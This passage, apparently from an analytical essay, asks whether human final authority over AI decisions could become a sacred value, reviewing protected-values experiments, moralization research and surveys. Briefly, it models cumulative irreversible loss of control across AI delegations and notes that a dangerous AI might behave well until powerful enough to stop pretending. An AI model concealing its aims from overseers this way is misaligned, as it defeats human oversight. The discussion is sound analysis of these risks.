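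Perhaps they rounded such tiny odds down to zero, which wouldn't be evidence of a weak commitment. The last experiment therefore also varied the amount of harm, from 1 to 125 instances of, for example, racial discrimination or refusal of life-saving surgery. The amount affected answers about protected values roughly as much as answers about ordinary ones, contrary to what people claim. The order of the questions also mattered. People accepted violations of their protected values 36% of the time if they rated the specific risks first, but only 18% if they first stated their principles. The researchers found this hard to interpret. If the order effect is real, a hospital's staff would be wise to agree on a principle before the company shows them any figures.

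An infinite value would also rule out everyday risks. Suppose you must cross a street to collect a $1,000 prize, with a tiny probability p of being killed by a car. If your life has infinite value to you, your expected loss is infinite for any p above zero, so no finite prize could justify crossing. People do cross streets, so they must be weighing the risk differently. They may ignore risks below some threshold, or they may give life a very large finite value V and cross when p × V is smaller than the prize. Someone who accepts a one-in-ten-million risk of death for $1,000 is behaving as if V were below $10 billion.

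We can't tell from the wheat experiment which method people use. Approval declines gradually as the risk rises, but this would happen whether each person weighed the risk or different people had different thresholds. In either case, "never" seems to mean something like "not at any risk I would notice".

### How negligible risks add up

A threshold works well enough for a risk taken once but badly for a policy because, as Baron and Leshner point out, applying a policy repeatedly turns a probability into a frequency. If each decision of a certain kind has a 10% chance of wiping out a species, about one in ten such decisions will do so, and with enough decisions at least one extinction is nearly certain.

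The same arithmetic applies to delegation. Imagine that 1,000 institutions each hand a decision to an AI system, and that each delegation independently carries a 0.1% chance of an irreversible loss of control. The 0.1% is made up for illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. Each institution has a 99.9% chance of avoiding the loss, so the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one loss is therefore

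1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The chance would be about 10% with 100 delegations and over 99% with 5,000, even though every institution could truthfully call its own risk negligible.

Keeping the total risk across 1,000 delegations down to 1% requires each one to carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 100,000. The acceptable risk for any single delegation therefore depends on how many others there will be, which a hospital administrator cannot know. Her intuitions won't help much either. In the wheat experiment, people with protected values rarely accepted odds of 1 in 1,000, but they accepted 1 in 100,000 about 28% of the time. At those odds, 100,000 independent delegations would again carry a 63% chance of at least one loss.

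The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which they may not be if many hospitals buy the same system. If all 1,000 delegations could only fail together, the chance of any loss would be just 0.1%, but control would be lost everywhere at once. The average number of losses is one in both cases. Correlation makes a loss less likely but more catastrophic, which is little comfort to people who fear losing control everywhere.

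The loss is also irreversible. If institutions could notice a failure and take back control, a 63% chance of at least one failure might be tolerable, just as a country tolerates occasional mistakes by its hospitals. An absolute rule against delegation stops the risk from accumulating without anyone having to keep count, but it also forbids delegations that add almost no risk.

### When refusing becomes expensive

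The experiments so far used hypothetical choices that had no consequences for the participants. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, say that most research on public deference to sacred values also took place in low-stakes settings. They argue that deference must decline as stakes rise, since people can't commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause. A value is pseudo-sacred if people declare it exempt from trade-offs but sacrifice it when upholding it would require too much.

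In their view, shadow pricing is inevitable. A shadow price is the price a decision implies, even if nobody states it. If a hospital refuses an AI system that would save £1 million a year but accepts one that would save £20 million, it has priced its doctors' final authority somewhere between those amounts, even if it publicly denies doing so.

The argument is hard to dispute for a community that holds many things sacred and has one budget to protect them all. It is weaker as a prediction about any one value, because a community could honour a single expensive value absolutely by spending less on the others. Paying for a sacred value also differs from passing up a gain. A hospital that refuses a cheaper AI system can keep its present budget and doctors, so the refusal adds nothing to its expenses. It could therefore last a long time, until rivals that have delegated their decisions to AI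 begin to take the hospital's patients and staff. The forgone gain then becomes a loss, which people are less willing to bear.

The argument is also compatible with the finding by Ginges and colleagues that moral absolutists became angrier when a deal included a material benefit, because being offered a large sum is different from having to pay one. An absolutist could be insulted by the offer of a billion dollars and still be unable to pay a billion dollars to uphold the value. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic don't expect people to abandon the language of absolutes. They think its attraction is strong and perhaps even essential for social cohesion.

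### How the question is put

Some evidence that people with protected values ignore consequences comes from questions like this one. A dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but would kill 2 species downstream. Would you open it, and what is the largest number of species you would be willing to kill by doing so? Someone who cared only about the total would accept up to 19. People with protected values tend to give lower numbers than others, so they would let more species die through inaction rather than cause deaths themselves. Psychologists call this omission bias.

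Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave this kind of question to half of a group of 74 students and got the usual result. The other half answered yes or no to whether they would open the dam if it killed 2 species, then 6, 10, 14 and 18. In this format, people with protected values accepted more harm than people without them, as long as it prevented a greater harm. The more of the relevant values students held as protected, the less sensitive to consequences they appeared in the first format (a correlation of −0.57) and the more sensitive in the second (0.38).

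Bartels and Medin suggest that the original question leads people to focus on whether to act at all, while the series implies that some trade is appropriate and leads them to focus on getting a good one. They compare this to selling a family heirloom. You may be reluctant to sell it at any price, but if you decide to sell, the same respect for it may make you insist on the best price.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The groups were small, and in one of the three scenarios the difference was unreliable in both formats. The paper also acknowledges Baron's objection that people who give the most extreme answers may just prefer acting or not acting, whatever the numbers. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to infer from one questionnaire that people are insensitive to consequences, since those who refuse to discuss a trade may care most about the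 outcome.

A public consultation on the hospital's contract could therefore get very different answers depending on who writes the questions. "Should a machine ever have the final say over who gets a bed?" encourages people to refuse. They are more likely to consider how many lives would justify the system if asked, "Would you accept the system if it prevented 10 deaths a year? What about 30, or 50?" Comparing options can have a similar effect. Bartels (2008) found that people's moral rules influenced their approval of harmful decisions when they judged each decision alone, but that total harm mattered when they judged two side by side. A purchasing committee usually compares the doctors' error rate with the machine's side by side.

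Omission bias could make protected values much better at keeping a machine out than at removing one. People with protected values tolerate deaths that result from an omission more easily than deaths that result from an act. This would at first help people who want to keep decisions in human hands, because installing the machine is an act, while any deaths it would have prevented result from an omission. After the machine has been running for a few years, leaving it in place becomes the omission. Switching it off would then be an act, and patients might die as a result.

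### Breaking a rule and still wanting it

People also violate their protected values in everyday life. Someone who says that no benefit could justify the loss of a species may buy products whose manufacture contributes to it. Baron and Leshner think the value can still be real. A person who notices the inconsistency may feel guilty and regret the purchase without revising the value, and may want governments to act on the value she holds on reflection. Similarly, a duty doctor who approves forty admissions lists an hour at night without reading them might vote for a law that gave her the time and the power to change them, precisely because she knows she doesn't read them.

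This reply answers the evidence about behaviour, but it doesn't fully answer the experiments, in which people abandoned some of their absolutes after being asked to reflect. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", which seems a little harsh given their own results. About nine in ten absolute answers survived the first experiment, and most of the challenged absolutes remained even in the fourth, where the challenge worked best. People who give up an absolute can also still hold the value strongly, demanding a very large benefit before they will sacrifice it.

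A public rule can survive even if not every citizen holds it absolutely. A ban on selling votes can last although some voters would sell theirs for £50, as long as few people want to legalise the trade and officials enforce the ban. A ban on giving machines the final say could likewise survive many private exceptions. It would be in more danger if the people with the power to amend it met every year to compare the machine's latest results with the doctors'.

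## How does something become sacred, and could human authority follow that path?

Americans used to treat smoking mostly as a matter of taste, and many later came to see it as a vice. Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997), in *Moralization and becoming a vegetarian*, give this as an example of moralization, in which a morally neutral preference becomes a value. To become sacred, human authority over AI would have to go through at least this change. If the hospital's staff see a doctor's veto as only a contract feature, they can give it up for a discount without feeling they have wronged anyone.

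Sacralization goes further than disapproval because it makes people object to permitting a violation in exchange for money. Governments that disapprove of smoking still tax cigarettes and spend the revenue, and few people mind. People would object strongly if a government licensed and taxed the sale of votes.

### From preference to value

In *The Process of Moralization* (1999), Rozin explains that once an activity is moralized, governments and other institutions pay more attention to it, people feel entitled to censure those who engage in it, and parents pass their attitude on to their children more reliably. People also look for more reasons to support their view. All of these effects would help protect human authority, because the members of a purchasing committee change every few years, and new members with no values on the matter would start by comparing prices.

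But moralizing an activity doesn't necessarily make it less tempting. Rozin and colleagues compared people who gave up meat for their health with people who gave it up on moral grounds. Both groups liked meat about equally, though the researchers had expected a difference. Similarly, a doctor might think it wrong to let a machine choose her patients and still be relieved when it does so at three in the morning.

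That comparison describes moralized attitudes but doesn't explain how people acquire them. According to Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, psychologists know very little about how moralization happens, including whether it is sudden or gradual. So nobody has a tested method for turning human authority into a moral issue, let alone a sacred one.

People can hold the same opinion with different degrees of moral conviction. The psychologist Linda Skitka measures this conviction by asking people how closely their view of an issue is connected to their core beliefs about right and wrong. Two people may both oppose abortion, for example, one out of deep conviction and the other mainly because her church does. So if a survey finds that most patients prefer human doctors, we still know little about how many would think it wrong to let a machine decide.

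Some researchers also distinguish recognising that an issue is moral from coming to feel more strongly about it. This matters for AI because most people have probably never considered who should be able to overrule a hospital admissions system. A news story about the system turning away a dying patient would anger almost everyone, but those who saw only a technical failure would ask for better software. The story would strengthen a norm of human authority only among people who already thought a human should have been able to intervene.

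### Seeing the sacred from a distance

A sacred value belongs to a community, unlike a moral conviction, which one person can hold alone. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim thought that sacred values serve to unite the community, because people who revere the same things and take part in the same rites come to feel that they belong together. Hanson (2023), in *We See The Sacred From Afar, To See It The Same*, accepts this and tries to explain why people think so vaguely about the things they revere. He lists 68 reported features of treating things as sacred. An earlier version of the list, summarised in the online essay *Sacred values of future AIs*, includes the familiar dislike of prices and a fear that any compromise will lead to losing everything.

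Hanson draws on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant things in simple, abstract terms and about nearby things in detail. Suppose a man is ill. He thinks about side effects and the odds of recovery, while his healthy friends think about medicine in general. They may then disagree about his treatment, which is a problem if a shared reverence for medicine is supposed to unite them. If he also thinks about his treatment as though it were distant, they will all see it the same way.

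The disadvantage is that people make mistakes when they look from far away. In *Sacredness as Unity Induced Abstraction*, Hanson suggests that pursuing a sacred value together may matter more to a group than pursuing it effectively. His usual example is American medicine, which takes up about 18% of national output. He argues that in randomised trials people who received more medicine were no healthier, and that Americans don't want to check this because checking would feel like putting a price on life. Other economists interpret those trials differently.

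If Hanson is right, making human authority sacred could encourage the nominal oversight that a taboo ought to prevent. If a doctor signs every admissions list at a hospital, doctors appear from a distance to be making the decisions. Checking whether they really are would mean counting how many lists they sign per hour and how many changes they make, and people avoid inspecting sacred things that closely. Hanson also thinks that a sacred value binds a group only if its members don't believe that binding them is its purpose. A campaign that asked doctors to revere human authority because reverence is useful would therefore probably fail.

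The theory is plausible but not established. Hanson collected the features first and then found two hypotheses that could account for most of them. A better test would be to predict something not on the list, such as whether people who hold a value sacred know less about how well their institutions serve it.

### A nuclear programme becomes sacred

Most sacred values that psychologists study are old, but Atran's example, Iran's nuclear programme, is recent. A small study, *Emerging sacred values* (2009), suggested that some Iranians treated the programme as sacred, but did not establish whether they meant nuclear energy or nuclear weapons. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues therefore surveyed 1,418 Iranians about energy and another 579 about weapons (*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, 2010).

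Some participants (14% for energy and 13% for weapons) held the programme sacred, meaning they thought no benefit could justify stopping it. Each participant then read one of three hypothetical deals. In the basic version for energy, Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear energy programmes and surrender the facilities to the United Nations. A second version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third added the threat of more sanctions if Iran refused. Participants rated how much they approved of the deal and predicted how angry Iranians would be if their government accepted it.

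The money and the threat produced similar answers, so the researchers combined the two sets of responses. Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, adding either one lowered approval and raised predicted anger. The anger result is fairly firm (p = 0.013), but the approval result is weak, because it passes the usual threshold only in a test for change in the predicted direction alone (p = 0.04). People without a sacred value answered much the same whichever deal they read, even when it included $40 billion.

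For weapons, neither the money nor the threat backfired. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that energy was more sacred than weapons, and participants did associate it more strongly with national value, religious duty and being treated with respect. But only 75 people in the weapons survey held a sacred value, and the difference between the two surveys in how anger changed fell just short of statistical significance. There may have been a backfire effect for weapons that was too small to detect.

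The 14% comes from an online sample and isn't an estimate for Iran as a whole. Of the participants, 83% were men, about three quarters had a degree, and nearly half lived abroad. Sacred values were more common among participants in Iran than among those abroad (15.4% against 10.0%), and within Iran they were more common in rural provinces than in urban areas.

Iran's leaders had worked hard to encourage this attitude. They called the programme an inalienable right, and one minister compared the sanctions to those the Prophet Muhammad and his followers had endured. People with sacred values tended to be more religious and closer to the government. The rhetoric may have persuaded them, or they may have been ready to revere whatever the government defended. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

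The study is only modestly encouraging for anyone hoping to make human authority sacred. A state with a religious message and foreign enemies had reached only about one in seven respondents. Whether that is enough depends on who they are. If one in seven of the hospital's doctors held their authority sacred, a group of department heads could probably stop the contract, but a group of trainees probably could not.

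People in Iran who held sacred values also expected the sanctions to hurt the countries imposing them more than they hurt Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Perhaps people who refuse a trade on principle also come to believe that refusing does them little harm. Doctors who revered their own authority might likewise find reasons to doubt the trials in which the machine made fewer errors.

### What human authority has and lacks

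Smoking, the Iranian programme and Durkheim's theory suggest that a value is more likely to become sacred when people can connect it with harm or dignity, a group identifies with it, the group's members regularly reaffirm it in public, and they have a name for what violates it. Nobody has shown that all of these conditions are necessary.

Harm is a poor basis for making human authority sacred in the hospital's case. Smoking became easier to condemn once people could picture a child breathing the smoke, but the hospital's machine makes fewer errors than the doctors, so a campaign about harm would favour the machine. Someone can instead appeal to dignity and hold that a patient is owed a decision by a person who will answer for it, even if that person is wrong more often. That position is hard to defend to a patient who would die from a doctor's error that the machine would have avoided.

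Humanity is an obvious candidate for the group, but people seldom think of themselves as humans first. In Iran, the group was a nation facing foreign pressure. A country might also rally against an American or Chinese company whose software allocated its hospital beds. But it would be defending national rather than human authority, and might accept the same software from a domestic supplier. Professions may be more promising, since doctors and judges each already have a shared identity tied to making decisions.

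Gandhi made salt sacred during India's campaign against British rule, partly by making it in defiance of the law, which anyone near the sea could also do. Human authority has rituals too. Citizens vote, jurors take an oath and judges announce their sentences in open court, but a hospital draws up its admissions lists in private. It could hold a public ceremony in which doctors promised to decide every case themselves, but people might then revere the ceremony, or the signature, and pay little attention to whether doctors kept the promise.

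The violation also lacks a familiar name. Most people understand "bribery" and "perjury" at once, but there is no common word for letting a machine make the final decision. A critic of the hospital would have to explain how many lists the duty doctor receives and what happens if she changes one, and the company could dispute every detail. Autonomous weapons are easier to condemn because campaigners can call them "killer robots".

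### Popes and idols

The Vatican is already trying to connect human decision-making with dignity. In *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI that Pope Francis approved, two Church departments argue that humans, unlike machines, are moral agents because they can exercise freedom and accept the consequences of a decision. From this they conclude that decisions about patients' treatment "should never be delegated to AI". They also reject using AI to decide, mainly on grounds of cost or efficiency, who receives treatment. The hospital's contract would break the first rule and perhaps the second.

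The absolute language doesn't extend to every use of AI. The departments repeat Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, but they welcome AI as an aid to diagnosis. On systems that judge people by their past behaviour, they quote his advice to be cautious about delegating. More generally, they ask that ultimate responsibility rest with human decision-makers. This requirement is weaker than one for final authority, because a duty doctor with no time to change a list could still take the blame for it.

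The note also describes one kind of violation as idolatry, which in the Bible means worshipping an object that humans have made. It warns that people who look to AI as something greater than themselves risk idolatry, and that humanity could become enslaved to its own work. This warning could matter to believers, including many who aren't Catholic. It fits the hospital example less well, since an administrator can hand over the admissions list without worshipping AI.

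Pope Leo XIV has since raised the subject's status by devoting his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, to safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) compared the new encyclical to Francis's treatment of climate change and reported that it made the ethics of AI a religious imperative. The comparison is a reason for some caution, because governments still weigh emissions against economic growth a decade after Francis's intervention. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, attended the presentation, which may mean that developers are willing to accept religious limits or that they hope to influence those limits.

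### Taboos for everyday use

Schneider, in *A case for AI taboos*, also starts from idolatry but wants rules people would apply in ordinary life. He argues that heavy users of AI know its dangers but believe they are too careful to succumb, while everyone around them can see that they aren't. Taboos help because they forbid more than the harmful act itself. For example, some religious communities ban all statues, even those nobody worships, because people are bad at judging when they have begun to worship one.

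He proposes five taboos. People shouldn't pass on raw AI outputs, ask for more attention than they are willing to give, or give chatbots human names. They should find at least one human collaborator before promoting a project, and they shouldn't require workers or students to automate what they do. None of these taboos concerns final authority. Colleagues and friends can easily notice and name a violation of most of them, which is an advantage that final authority lacks.

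The hospital could borrow his method by forbidding anyone to look at the machine's list before a doctor has written her own, as well as forbidding the loss of a doctor's veto. That is stricter than necessary, because a doctor can read a recommendation and still decide for herself. But it would be easier to enforce, and it would protect her from agreeing with the machine out of habit. It would also take up her time, and some of the machine's better suggestions might arrive too late.

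Schneider isn't sure he would endorse his own list, and he has reservations about human supremacy over machines. He thinks a taboo works only if people suffer consequences for breaking it, but he acknowledges that communities have enforced taboos by shunning and stoning, and that people can become so fixated on a rule that they forget its purpose. His taboos would mostly not affect the hospital's contract, but people used to condemning small surrenders of judgment might recognise a large one sooner.

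### Waiting for a disaster

Taboos usually develop slowly, and AI may not leave much time for one to form. Some philosophers have therefore considered whether a shock could speed up the process. They aim for a lasting ban on research into advanced AI, which is a different goal from human final authority but faces the same problem of turning a mild worry into a firm refusal.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, discuss a proposal by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to use AI accidents as warning shots. The reasoning is that people won't support a ban until they see harm, so safety work that prevents small accidents could make a catastrophe more likely by keeping the public complacent. On this view, it may be better to let accidents happen and then campaign on them.

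Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to raise the risk of serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also doubt that raising the risk would lead to a ban. Companies can describe a small accident as a glitch they know how to fix, while a very large one might come too late to act on. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, so there would be no warning.

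An accident would also have to be the right kind to create respect for human authority. If the hospital's machine misread a scan, people would demand a more accurate machine. They would have more reason to demand a veto if a doctor had spotted the mistake and tried to correct it, but the contract didn't let her. Doctors also make fatal mistakes, and the company could publicise those just as effectively.

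Sterri and Skjelbred prefer to rely on job losses. If AI puts many people out of work quickly, unions and small businesses might join a movement against it in several countries at once. Speed matters because workers who lose their jobs gradually may blame themselves for not learning new skills, whereas a sudden shock gives them a common grievance. Campaigners might therefore support faster automation in the short run and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. Sterri and Skjelbred consider this ethically dubious but less so than exploiting accidents, since most people accept that firms may replace workers with machines.

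Sterri and Skjelbred list several ways the plan could go wrong. Unemployed experts might misuse AI, and economic misery could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international ban harder to agree. Campaigners would also find it difficult to lead a workers' movement after doing nothing to protect the workers. One group of campaigners would have to encourage automation while another organised the backlash, and the plan would fail if the public found out. AI might also become dangerous before it had displaced many people, although they reply that investors need profitable products along the way.

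Even a successful movement of this kind might not protect human authority. Workers who have lost their wages want that income back, and a government or a company can offer them money. The hospital could promise that no doctor would lose her job or any pay, and still let the machine decide who gets the beds.

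## Do people already treat human decision-making over AI as sacred?

Campaigners who want human authority to become sacred may not have to start from nothing. Some people already say that certain uses of AI are wrong however well they work, and psychologists have studied how many people hold this view and what they object to. For most uses they are a minority, and they seem to object more to AI itself than to the loss of a human's final say.

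### Machines without minds

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, ran nine studies on decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People disliked leaving these decisions to machines, even when the outcome was good, partly because they believed that a machine can neither fully think nor feel. They found a machine more acceptable as an adviser to a human. The aversion was difficult to eliminate, even when the researchers described machines as more expert or more capable of feeling.

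The result about advisers suggests that people care who decides as well as whether a machine is involved. But an aversion isn't a sacred value, because people can trade it off against other benefits. A patient who dislikes being assessed by a machine may still accept it if the hospital is good enough. The aversion could also fade if the reason for it becomes less convincing. Someone who objects to the bed-allocating system because it has no mind may stop objecting after years of talking to a chatbot that seems to have one.

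### Opponents who won't change their minds

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether opposition to AI is moral in a stronger sense. In representative samples of Americans, between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright, depending on the application. Most of these opponents held their view regardless of the risks and benefits (consequence insensitivity). Most also thought that a little of the practice was as wrong as a lot (quantity insensitivity), and that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it (universalism). An earlier version of the paper studied four applications, and most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of them: AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI.

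Opponents were therefore a minority even for the least popular application, and those who would never change their minds were a smaller minority. If two thirds of opponents were absolute, for example, they would make up 4% of Americans for the least opposed application and 29% for the most opposed. Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, similarly says in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that people who moralize AI are a minority, however loud they are and however much media attention they get.

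The media use a lot of moral language about AI. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues analysed American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that AI was moralized about as much as vaccines and genetically modified food, with surges after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. But headlines reflect what editors choose to print, which may differ from what their readers believe. American journalists may also be unusually worried about AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and describe the North American stories as having a cautionary bias.

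Americans may be unusual too. In a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries, 50% of Americans said that AI's effect on society was already negative, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported these results in *Nie chcą być "labradorami superinteligencji"* ("They don't want to be 'labradors of superintelligence'"). A share of absolute opponents measured in the United States may therefore overestimate the share in other countries.

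### One feeling about many uses

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also found that people who moralized one application of AI tended to moralize the others, and that a single general attitude explained this better than separate worries about each application. People still opposed some uses more than others, as the range from 6% to 44% shows. The researchers conclude that people have a general moral feeling about AI. Those who moralized it usually defended their opposition in practical terms, so the reasons they gave may not have been what caused it.

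A single factor is evidence against the idea that these people are defending human authority. If they mainly wanted to protect the human right to decide, their answers about AI that decides court cases should stand apart from their answers about AI that paints pictures, which has no power over anyone. A general distaste for AI could still stop the hospital's contract, but it would also turn people against software that helps doctors read scans, and the hospital might avoid it by removing the word "AI" from the brochure.

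The feeling predicts what people do. The researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days after the surveys to do a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People whose moralization scores were one standard deviation higher (a moderately large difference between two people) used AI 42% less. That is impressive for a survey some of them had taken more than a year and a half earlier. But participants who refused gave up only AI's benefit in one task, and they were deciding only about their own use.

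### Which jobs must stay human?

Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, asked more directly whether people would accept AI in a job if it performed better. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each participant rated a sample of occupations twice, first for current AI and then for a hypothetical AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a person. The public supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with the hypothetical AI, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. About 12% of occupations stayed off limits.

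The company selling the bed-allocating system makes the same offer of fewer errors at a lower cost, and that offer was enough to gain the public's support for more than a quarter of occupations. Most resistance to AI at work therefore seems to be a routine judgment about performance. The exceptions include clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Friis and Riley measured this kind of resistance with a scale of moral repugnance, the belief that using AI for something is inherently wrong whatever the benefits.

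The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists fraud examiners among the jobs where people morally object to using AI even when it is capable. Fraud examiners do little caregiving, but their conclusions can ruin someone. People may therefore moralize some jobs because of the judgments involved, which makes this case especially relevant to human authority.

Still, a job involves more than authority. The Institute lists caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership as common features of the rejected occupations. People may want a human judge, for example, because she listens to them and can feel pity. In that case they would object to a machine conducting the hearings, even if a human could reverse its rulings. They might object less to a kind and attentive human judge who had to read out a machine's verdict.

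### Machines that kill

Surveys about weapons come closer to measuring views on final authority, because their questions often specify whether a human approves the attack. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The mildest was analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, and the most extreme was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

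The researchers also measured principled opposition to lethal autonomy by asking whether people agreed with three statements, including one that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table shows how strongly this opposition and two other attitudes were associated with support for military AI, after allowing for participants' other views. Zero means no association, and a negative figure means less support.

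| Attitude | All six uses | Autonomous lethal system only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI benefits society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| AI is dangerous | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Principled opposition made no detectable difference to support for military AI in general. It did affect support for the autonomous lethal system, though the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance. Even there, belief in AI's benefits had an effect about four times as large.

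The lethal system was the least popular use in every country. But its average rating fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in the United Kingdom (3.89), so the public in the other eight countries did not, on average, reject a machine that kills without human approval. Jungherr and colleagues point out that an offensive weapon might have met more resistance than a defensive one. Campaigners against autonomous weapons usually have offensive ones in mind.

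Delegating tasks that don't involve killing bothered people much less. They rated AI-controlled drones that disrupt enemy communications fairly similarly to software that recommends evacuation routes, even though the drones act and the software only advises. The hospital's machine lies somewhere between a weapon and a route planner, because it attacks nobody, but people die if it puts them too far down the list. Which of the two the public would think of it as is an open question.

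Most surprisingly, people who thought AI was more dangerous supported its military use slightly more, even though the questions about danger included whether AI decision-making could make people lose control over their lives. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have feared falling behind other countries that were already building such systems. Others may just have thought AI was powerful, and therefore both useful and dangerous. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but the first resembles the competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. People who fear losing control to machines may support delegating decisions to them if they expect their enemies to do so first.

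### What makes a use of AI acceptable?

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, looked for a general explanation of why people accept some uses of AI and not others. They listed 100 uses, including letting AI determine criminal sentences and having a romantic relationship with a robot, and analysed the answers of 589 Americans, who judged 12 each. Participants marked whether each use was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was.

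These five qualities together predicted the average ratings very accurately. One of them was benefit, and taking benefit into account looks more like ordinary weighing than like a taboo. But averages can hide people who refuse to weigh anything. An average rating of 4 out of 7 could mean that everybody was unsure about a use, or that half the participants found it completely acceptable and the other half completely unacceptable. Participants also ticked the qualities shortly before they gave their ratings, which may have encouraged them to make the two consistent.

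People with more experience of AI were more accepting of its uses. Experience may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. If experience reassures people, a taboo that relied on suspicion of AI would weaken as hospitals, schools and offices adopted the technology.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked which ways of treating AI are acceptable. Participants found it highly acceptable to thank an AI assistant, but they also accepted shutting down a system that claimed to be conscious and asked to continue existing. Other surveys find similar support for human supremacy. In one cited by Eriksson and colleagues, 85% of Americans said AIs should remain subservient to humans. In The Center Square's 2026 poll, 77% of registered voters said AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans.

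These large majorities don't settle the matter, because the alternative in the Center Square poll was to make advanced AI systems eligible for legal rights or personhood. A voter can reject that and still let a machine make decisions, just as drivers obey traffic lights without thinking they have rights. The hospital's administrator could agree with the 77% and still sign the contract.

### What people do with chatbots

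People also let machines make personal decisions for them when nobody has asked them to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, adopt moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, found in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

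Some users called the chatbot "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and said it knew better than they did. Others asked what to write to a romantic partner, apparently sent the chatbot's answers word for word, and came straight back for the next message. A few later regretted messages like these because the words didn't sound like their own.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such harm. In the feedback data, these conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why. Under Tetlock's model, people who held their own authority sacred should feel tainted after surrendering it, but these users seem to have enjoyed it, at least at the time.

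The evidence is limited because it comes from one company's product, and users choose whether to leave feedback. In most cases the researchers could measure only the potential for harm, because they couldn't see what people did after the conversation. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deferring to someone isn't always disempowering, since adults sometimes do it willingly and for good reasons. Everyone in the study also kept final authority in the strict sense, because a user can ignore the chatbot or close the window. Someone who lets a chatbot write her love letters may still vote against allowing machine judges. But the conversations do suggest that some people readily stop using authority they have, which is also the problem with a duty doctor who approves every list.

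Disliking AI may offer little protection against its influence. *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей* ("Dislike of artificial intelligence does not reduce its influence on people"), an article on the Ukrainian news site Ракурс, describes experiments in which more than 1,250 people made investment decisions with real money at stake. Most said they would rather have a human adviser. The researchers then randomly assigned each person advice from a human or an AI and let them revise their decisions. Human and AI advice influenced their decisions equally.

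This seems to conflict with the grading task, in which people who moralized AI used it much less. One possible explanation is that participants in the grading task could choose whether to use AI, while the investors received its advice regardless. Another is that most of the investors only preferred humans, which is weaker than thinking AI morally wrong. If the first explanation is right, moral opposition affects whether people seek out AI, but has less effect once an institution gives them its recommendations, as with the duty doctor, who receives the machine's list on her screen forty times an hour.

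### Opposing AI without protecting authority

People in the surveys gave up nothing by refusing AI. Someone who says that no benefit could justify legal AI doesn't then have to pay a lawyer, and Baron and Leshner's experiments showed that some absolute answers soften when people look for exceptions. Respondents may also reject the premise of a question. When Friis and Riley asked people to imagine a machine doing a therapist's job better, some may have thought that no machine could. Their objections would then seem principled but rest on doubts about performance, and a good enough machine might change their minds.

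Opposition to self-driving cars raises the same difficulty. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*, which argues that self-driving cars would save many lives, reports a poll in which 41% of respondents wanted their city or town to ban the cars and 28% wanted to allow them. Those who wanted a ban may think that a human should drive no matter how safe the cars are, but they may equally not know the safety statistics or not believe them.

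Another problem is that most of the questions concern the use of AI or its suitability for a job, rather than who has final authority. In one hypothetical hospital, software examines patients, talks to their families and draws up the admissions list, but a doctor has the time and the power to reverse anything it does. In a second, human doctors do all the examining and comforting, then carry out a list from a machine that nobody can overrule. People who find AI in medicine repugnant will probably prefer the second hospital, while people who hold human final authority sacred should prefer the first.

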